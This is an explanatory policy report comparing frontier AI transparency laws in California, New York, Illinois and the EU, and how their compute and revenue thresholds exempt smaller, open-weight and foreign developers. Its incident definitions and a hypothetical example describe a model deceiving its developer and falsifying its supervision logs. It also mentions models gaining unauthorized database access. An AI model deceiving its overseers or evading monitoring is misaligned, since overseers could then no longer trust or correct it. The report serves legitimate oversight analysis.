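# Who frontier AI transparency laws leave out: smaller laboratories, open-weight models and foreign developers

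## What the laws require and why transparency is said to help under any threat

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose how they manage the risk of large-scale harm. California enacted the first in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) followed in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced most of its text. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader regulation adopted in 2024, contains comparable rules for general-purpose models.

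The three state laws are closely related. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, and convened experts to propose an alternative. They reported in June 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as an attempt to carry out their recommendations with a much lighter touch. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul of New York thought the original RAISE Act too broad and not specific enough, and the March amendments aligned it with SB 53. The law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

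Thresholds of computing power and revenue deliberately exclude most developers from a standard of this kind. In the findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may be needed then.

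### Basic terms

The AI models these laws address are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well on its training material. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

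The state laws define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to complete 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer itself.

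A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model or has begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish the weights, which makes the model an *open-weight model* that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change. A *derivative* is a model that someone makes by modifying existing weights, usually through further training, and this costs far less than training a model from scratch. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, without needing access to its weights, so that the new model acquires similar abilities at lower cost. Both techniques let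 a developer obtain abilities for which someone else supplied most of the compute.

The state laws define *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

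Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So a developer cannot dismiss a risk by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same answers.

### What developers must disclose

The central document is the *frontier AI framework*, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website, put into practice and comply with. It must cover ten matters, including how the developer decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it reviews those measures before deployment, how it protects unreleased weights against theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

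The developer largely decides what goes into the framework. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law prescribes specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them. Gluck doubts that this difference in wording has much practical effect.

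Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a *transparency report* when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report lists the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns danger, and only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks.

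*Incident reports* go to state officials. All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

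A frontier developer in California has 15 days from discovery to report an incident. In New York it has 72 hours from when it determines, or has enough information to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a limit of 72 hours. Under all three measures, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit drops to 24 hours and the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

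Companies don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. *Summaries of risk from internal use* partly fill this gap. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the responsible office has to agree to it. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so its value depends on how often and how seriously the developer assesses the risk.

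Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports but may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws. Officials instead publish yearly reports that anonymize and aggregate the incident information, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois.

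**Example – A model that interferes with its own monitoring**

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer finds that a model in internal use has been falsifying the logs staff use to supervise it. No test provoked this behaviour, and the developer immediately concludes that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident to New York and Illinois by March 4 and to California by March 16. The public has no right to any of these reports. Unless the developer or an official discloses more, readers outside government will first learn of the incident from the aggregated state reports of January 2028, which will not name the developer.

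Two further provisions help officials check what developers tell them. All three laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on such risks and raise concerns with the authorities, but the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

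Illinois requires the most verification. From 2028, each large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's disclosure and framework requirements, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, but that the final laws in California and New York left them out.

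### The four laws side by side

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" and brings the heavier duties |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
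| Dates of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
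| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the Department's office for missing or false registration filings | Attorney General; the Agency for missing or false registration filings | European Commission |

National Law Review reports that the Illinois governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and that many of its substantive obligations begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine gives 2027 for registration with the state and whistleblower protection, and 2028 for frameworks and audits. The engrossed bill sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, which suggests that those duties begin in 2027 with the act itself. In that first year, Illinois law would not ensure that a large developer's transparency report included its most useful part, the risk summaries, because these describe assessments made under a framework that Illinois would not yet require. The delay probably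 matters little in practice, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

The European rules resemble the state laws more in purpose than in form. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. If a model carries systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes only to the AI Office or to business customers, so Europeans may learn more about a developer's safety framework from a document published to comply with California law.

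### The claim that disclosure helps whatever the danger

People who study AI risk disagree about where the danger lies. Some worry most about misuse, in which a person uses a model to build a weapon or attack a computer network. Others worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Other concerns are accidents, in which an unreliable system fails in a setting that depends on it, and a race, in which each developer cuts its safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. A measure that reduces one of these risks can do nothing about another, or make it worse. For instance, restricting access to a model may keep it from criminals, but does not stop its developer from losing control of it.

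Transparency seems useful even if no one has identified the right threat in advance. Governments can use published results of weapons-related tests to see which AI abilities they need to prepare for. A report that a model deceived its operators is evidence about misalignment, and a report of a loss of control that injured people may help other developers avoid the same failure. Disclosure can also reveal a race between companies, since a company that lowers its standards to keep pace has to publish the new version and justify it within 30 days.

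*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the state's expert group, makes the policy version of this argument. It sums up its principles as "trust but verify" and tries to weigh the benefits of innovation against material risks without committing to a single forecast. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then check their claims. The guide argues that some hypothetical risks are now documented, because models have found unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

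Transparency also has support from people who expect far less from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that talk of imminent superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. They favour resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can fully predict. They count adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection among the resilience measures that would help even if their forecast proved wrong. They do not include open model releases in that group because, although they value the competition such releases bring, they accept that the releases could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

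*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and surpass humans within a few years, starts from expectations nearly opposite to those of Narayanan and Kapoor. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several contributors to the scenario later in 2025, nevertheless endorses transparency, auditing and reporting. Both sides also agree that governments need the capacity to follow what happens inside the industry, and that a rapid, secret escalation of AI capability within a company would be bad.

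This agreement deserves some weight. The two groups differ on the speed of progress and the likelihood of catastrophe, so a measure both support cannot depend on a premise that only one accepts. But while both judge disclosure useful, it could help against every kind of danger and still help only a little against each. The argument also covers different types of threat but largely leaves out how many developers could cause them. A law that keeps officials well informed about five companies might not do so for fifty, whichever danger turns out to be real.

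### Four ways in which disclosure is meant to work

Supporters of transparency expect it to have four effects: early warning, pressure on developers to keep their own commitments, evidence for later policy, and reassurance between rivals. Considering these separately makes it clearer how much the benefits depend on who discloses.

The most intuitive argument for transparency is that it gives early warning. According to SB 53's findings, timely incident reports enable government to monitor and respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. But of the events the law defines as critical safety incidents, only deceptive behaviour by a model is reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, does not count if nobody is hurt. Warning ahead of harm must therefore come mainly from the risk summaries in transparency reports and the confidential summaries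 on internal use, both of which only large frontier developers must provide.

Disclosure gives officials early warning only if a dangerous ability appears first at a developer that must report it. The laws don't need to cover every developer if the covered companies are well ahead of the rest, because their disclosures then forecast what others will be able to do later and give officials time to prepare. If an uncovered developer develops the ability first, or only a few weeks later, officials may learn of it from its effects.

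According to the same findings, the major companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The case for holding developers to their commitments rests on these gaps and on how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. Under the state laws, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

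A company that promises less is less likely to break its promises, so under this design a framework with vague thresholds is safer for the company than one with exact thresholds. The company must justify changes to its framework, but it can still weaken its promises. Public criticism is supposed to discourage this, which assumes that the developer has a reputation to protect and customers or staff who care. The design also assumes that an attorney general can bring the developer before a court. Even a strict framework at one laboratory does not restrain another that has published nothing.

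Disclosure also produces evidence for later policy. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call the underlying problem an evidence dilemma, because governments may entrench ineffective rules by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting. The laws provide ways to use the evidence. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's office can propose amendments in its annual report and, under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

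Disclosure can provide useful evidence without covering every developer, as long as those who report are a suitable sample. The developers who report under these laws are rich, mostly have dedicated safety staff, and often control access to their models through their own servers. Their reports are good evidence about similar companies, but much weaker evidence about a small team that downloads open weights and removes the safeguards, or a laboratory that has never tested for dangerous abilities. A legislature considering whether to extend the law to such developers would need to know about these cases.

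Reassurance between rivals is the most ambitious of the four, and the state legislatures did not claim it. In their findings, they cited accountability, competition and public trust. In a race, a company that would prefer to test a model for another two months may release it now if it suspects that a competitor is skipping the same tests. If each can see that the other has committed to comparable precautions and is keeping to them, both can be careful without fear of falling behind. The same reasoning applies to governments that distrust one another's laboratories.

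Transparency can reassure competitors only if each believes what the others publish, which is difficult when companies write their own summaries and may redact them. The information that would reassure a rival most, about what a company is doing internally with its unreleased models, goes to officials in confidence. Illinois' audits may make published claims more credible from 2028. Most importantly, every competitor that matters has to take part. A laboratory worried about a fast-moving rival abroad, or a start-up below the thresholds, is not reassured by the frameworks of the companies that do disclose.

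## The compute threshold and the capable models below it

A developer has no duties under the three state laws until it trains, or begins to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its revenue matters only once it passes that threshold. A laboratory that builds a dangerous model with less compute doesn't have to describe it to the public or report an incident to officials, even if it earns billions. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 seem to fall below the threshold, some by a factor of about ten.

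### What counts toward the total

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the definitions reproduced by CounselStack, a legal research service. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers rely on these later stages for much of a model's skill at programming and long tasks, so counting only the original run would leave out compute that directly affects how dangerous the model is. New York's amended law uses the same wording.

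The count includes both integer and floating-point operations and does not adjust for numerical precision. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, even though chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

The definition leaves some accounting questions open. It does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data with another model, or to run experiments that don't contribute to the final model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists synthetic data and distillation among the practices that complicate the accounting. Repeated calculations also complicate the count. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes using this technique selectively. Recalculating all of these results would increase the number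 of operations by about a third without improving what the model learned.

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs, a tenth of the American figure. As *The California Report* explains, EU regulators may also consider a model's benchmark results, size, training data, energy use or reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold. The state laws give officials no comparable way to bring an individual model under the law.

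### Estimating compute from published figures

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

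The word "active" matters because many leading open-weight models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a small share of their parameters. DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro, the largest model in the V4 family, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Pretraining, the long first run on general text, would therefore take this model past the American threshold only with an enormous amount of data:

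10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

The model would reach the European threshold with a tenth as many tokens, about 34 trillion. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion, and a technical note titled *deepseek v4 pro* puts the number at 33 trillion. By these figures, training took an estimated 9.4 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the American threshold but only 3 to 6 percent below the European one.

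The estimate covers only pretraining. DeepSeek then trained specialist versions of the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and used distillation to merge their skills into one model. If this later work took more than about 6 percent as much compute as pretraining, the total passes 10^25. To pass 10^26, it would have to take more than nine times as much compute as pretraining. The later stages could well determine whether the EU's presumption applies, but they probably make no difference in California.

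The table uses the same calculation to show how much pretraining text other models with published parameter counts would need to reach the two thresholds.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed for 10^25 | Tokens needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |
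| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 51 trillion | 510 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23 billion | 72 trillion | 720 trillion |

The parameter counts come from the developers' own documents, which are Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3*, *GLM-5* (2026), *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). Kimi K3 has by far the most active parameters and is the most likely of the five to exceed the European threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot used the same amount of text for K3, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If it used as much text as DeepSeek did, pretraining took about 2 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, Moonshot would have needed roughly five times DeepSeek's data or a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which these estimates again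 leave out.

The number of chips and the length of a training run give an independent estimate of the compute used. The A.X K2 team, part of a South Korean government project to build national AI models, planned to train the model for about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, the total would be about 3 × 10^24. Even at four times that speed, the total would be about an eighth of the American threshold.

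Both methods are rough. The formula leaves out the operations that relate distant parts of a long text, and the hardware estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. These errors matter a great deal for a model 3 percent below a threshold but very little for one at a tenth of it.

These models are capable. K2-Horizon's developers report that it beats at least one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on two tests of agentic work, in which a model completes a task over many steps using software tools, but trails on expert-level science. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a Carnegie Mellon University test of whether models can turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks, well behind the leading closed models but ahead of the previous open-weight best of 24 percent. Models below the threshold can also be poorly protected. Singer and Phillips-Robins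 point out that DeepSeek's models of late 2025 fell below it, although a US government testing centre had found them far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and to prompts that bypass their safeguards.

### Efficiency gains lower the compute that a given ability requires

The threshold stays at 10^26 until legislators change it, but the compute needed for any particular ability keeps falling. Researchers find better model designs, better training methods and better ways to select data, and each improvement lets a later developer reach the same result with fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

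t = log 10 ÷ log r

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. At sixfold a year, it takes about 1.3 years. An ability that first appeared in January 2026 in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 by early 2028 in the slower case, or by spring 2027 in the faster one. If the first model to show the ability used five times the 10^26 threshold, later developers could reproduce it below the threshold after about 18 months in the slower case, or 11 months in the faster one.

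Estimates of the annual rate differ widely, and neither of these should be treated as a constant. Researchers have to infer the rate by comparing models that also differ in size, data and purpose. Progress on a general measure, such as how well a model predicts text, may not carry over to a specific dangerous skill. Some improvements work well only at large scale, so a small laboratory may gain less from them. The calculation also assumes that other developers learn the methods quickly, which is plausible when a technique is published but less so when a company keeps it secret.

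The leading companies also benefit from efficiency improvements, so these alone do not necessarily shrink their lead. But for a law concerned with mass casualties, a model's absolute ability matters more than its rank. A model that can give useful help with a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear, and each year more developers can afford to build a similar model.

### Distillation and New York's repealed clause

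Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher), can shorten this process because the developer does not have to repeat the work that produced the teacher. The teacher may have taken 10^26 operations or more to train. Under the state definitions, this compute does not appear to count toward the student's total, at least when another company trained the teacher. The student can therefore be more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

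A student model usually learns best the skills its training examples cover, and it may remain weaker than the teacher at others. This limit is only modestly reassuring, because someone who wants one dangerous skill does not need a model that is good at everything.

New York's legislature tried to address the problem. As Gluck records, the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if it was produced by distilling a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation clause would have reached far smaller projects than the main definition. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the compute threshold.

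The clause on distilled models would mainly have stopped a large company from treating the smaller, cheaper versions of its own models as exempt. It would not have reached many more developers, because the original duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a competitor's model would have owned a frontier model without having to make any of the disclosures.

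The March 2026 amendments removed New York's distillation clause. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, adopts California's definition, which has no such clause, so a distilled model now counts only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Several widely read comparisons, including Gluck's, predate the change and can mislead on this point. Brookings' explainer *What is California's AI safety law?* also describes the earlier New York text. Readers can quickly tell the versions apart by the maximum penalty for a first violation, which was $10 million in the June 2025 bill and is $1 million after the amendments.

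### Compute at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute each time it runs, for example by letting it reason longer, having several copies work on the same problem, or asking for many answers and keeping the best. This compute doesn't count toward the 10^26 threshold because it isn't used for training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and emerging British practice, and found that none of them counts the compute used to run a model.

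Repeated attempts show the effect most simply. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on any one attempt, the attempts are independent, and the user can tell at once whether one has worked. The chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, 60 attempts of a million tokens each would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek V4 Pro.

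Repeated attempts help less on real tasks than in this example. A model that lacks the necessary knowledge will often fail in the same way every time, so its attempts are not independent. Success can also be hard to recognize. An attacker knows within seconds whether a piece of code has broken into a computer, but someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether the model's advice was sound. Extra compute at the time of use therefore probably weakens the threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

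Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the developer relies on repeated sampling and longer reasoning. The hundredfold ratio is illustrative and no experiment has established it, but the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify three other ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, and enlarging a model after its first training. Under SB 53, a developer that does any of these to its own model has to add the new compute to the old, which closes part of the gap. How to count compute when someone modifies another company's weights is a question for the discussion of open-weight releases.

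### Uncertainty over which models pass the threshold

It is hard to tell which models the laws cover today. According to a Brookings article, no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Yet the same article says the law applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both statements can be true only if these companies had begun to train larger models, because high revenue alone does not make a company a large frontier developer.

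Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in October 2025, reported by contrast that outside analysts put a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information, put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

The outside estimates are more convincing. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, is estimated at about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the best-funded American companies could afford far larger training runs, so a gap of several orders of magnitude seems unlikely. But these estimates depend on assumptions about how many chips a company used, for how long and how efficiently, and they can be wrong by a factor of two or more. It can therefore be unclear whether a model near 10^26 operations is above the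 threshold.

The documents that the laws require may not show whether a model crossed the compute threshold. The basic transparency report does not have to state the training compute, though a company that publishes one is implicitly treating its model as a frontier model. If a company publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it stayed below the threshold, misjudged its total or ignored the law. From 2027, large frontier developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with the state. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to name the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. It does not require the compute figure, although the responsible office may ask for additional information.

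In practice, each developer decides for itself whether the law applies. *The California Report* warns about this, citing an earlier New York rule on AI that also let companies determine their own coverage. Many apparently concluded that they had nothing to disclose. The risk is smaller for the largest AI companies, which analysts and journalists watch closely, than for a less prominent company whose training runs approach the threshold without much notice.

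Regulators can check developers' compute figures independently, but only in part. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, US and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures, with no technical means of confirming them or detecting undeclared runs. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long for billing purposes, and officials could compare these records with a developer's claims. But the records do not cover companies that train in their own data centres, and if a developer divides its work among several providers, each holds only part of the evidence. Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 more years to spread widely enough.

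### How many models will cross the line

Because the threshold is fixed, growth in computing power will bring more models above it even if legislators do nothing. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. The study projects the world's total AI compute, then divides the part available for training among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Under this method, the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year.

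The figures could be too low or too high. The underlying database includes only notable models, so Kumar and Manning regard their central estimates as closer to a lower bound. But the size pattern predates the recent growth in reinforcement learning and in the compute used to run models. If developers now use more of their chips for running models and fewer for very large training runs, the true number could be lower than estimated.

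The forecast also counts models rather than developers, so it does not show how many companies the laws would cover. A hundred models above the threshold would give officials more documents to read, but those documents could all come from the same ten companies. The laws would cover a much broader part of the industry if forty companies had trained the models.

A fixed compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As more models cross it, regulators have more to supervise, and companies with unremarkable models will ask for relief. Ansari's paper on hardware mentions a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly, and notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. Meanwhile, efficiency gains and distillation let smaller training runs produce abilities that once required very large ones. Raising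 the threshold reduces the number of models to supervise but misses more of the capable ones, and lowering it has the opposite effect. By 2028 the American threshold could cover a hundred models and still miss several with the abilities that alarmed legislators in 2025.

### Why compute may still be a useful first filter

The strongest reason to keep a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and so knows which duties to prepare for. The A.X K2 team, for example, set its compute budget from the number of chips and days available. A developer gets test results only once the model exists and learns the number of users only after release, so a law that depended on either could hardly require safe practices during training.

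Compute is also comparatively easy to define, and experts agree much more closely on how to count operations than on how to test whether a model could help build a weapon. Counting takes little effort and spares almost every university group and small company a more difficult assessment. A developer planning a training run of 10^22 operations can be confident that the state laws do not apply.

*The California Report* accepts these advantages but advises against using training compute alone. It recommends using compute, if at all, as an initial filter to find developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. The experts who commented on its draft disagreed about how useful such thresholds are, but all acknowledged significant flaws.

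A filter of this kind can make two mistakes. It can select a harmless model, such as a large video generator, because models for different kinds of output use very different amounts of compute. The developer then has some unnecessary paperwork. The filter can also miss a dangerous model, which is worse when the danger is catastrophic. A good first filter would therefore be set low, and a second stage would release the models that turned out to be harmless. European law follows part of this design, with a lower threshold and a power to designate models beneath it.

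The state laws set a threshold ten times higher, and their second test, revenue, only reduces the duties of developers who pass the first. They provide no individual review of models below 10^26 operations, however capable. California's yearly review can recommend a different definition, but it cannot extend the law to a particular model that has caused concern. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining used less than a tenth of the threshold, so a new definition would cover it only if it cut the threshold drastically or relied on something other than compute.

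## The revenue threshold and the smaller laboratories

Once a developer passes the compute threshold, how much it must disclose depends on its revenue. If it took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it must publish a safety framework and summarize its risk assessments. Otherwise it must publish little more than a product description, even if it has billions of dollars in the bank and its model is as capable as a higher-revenue developer's.

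### What counts as revenue

All three state laws share a definition, reproduced by CounselStack, that counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from any source. Gross revenue is income from sales before costs are subtracted, so a laboratory that loses billions of dollars a year can still count as large. Money raised from investors is not revenue.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. An AI team inside a large carmaker would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a training run above the compute threshold. A chip company that buys a tenth of a start-up does not normally control it, so the chip company's sales do not count toward the start-up's revenue. The laws do not define control, so it is unclear whether an investor with a 30 percent stake and several board seats would be an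 affiliate.

The laws also don't specify which accounting rules apply. When a laboratory sells through a cloud company, it may record the customer's whole payment as revenue or only the share it keeps. For a company near the revenue threshold, that choice could determine which duties apply to it.

The test counts revenue from any source, so many companies would meet it. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article critical of the bill, cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Almost none of them train frontier models, so few have duties under the bill. Any that began training one would have the full set of duties from the start, and the article describes this as a small reason for such companies to license a model instead of building one.

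### What each group owes

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report risks (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel (California and Illinois) | No | Yes |
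| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments in transparency reports | No | Yes |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the state's costs (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaching disclosure duties | No | Yes |

Smaller developers' most useful duty is to report incidents, but they have no duty to look for them. A laboratory that never assesses catastrophic risk may not recognize when a model's deception has increased that risk enough to be reportable. A developer can also comply with the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk by saying nothing about it.

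The amending bill published by the New York State Senate also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic AI research, regardless of their revenue. Gluck notes that California has no equivalent exemption.

### Penalties for large developers only

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they share the first three duties at least in part.

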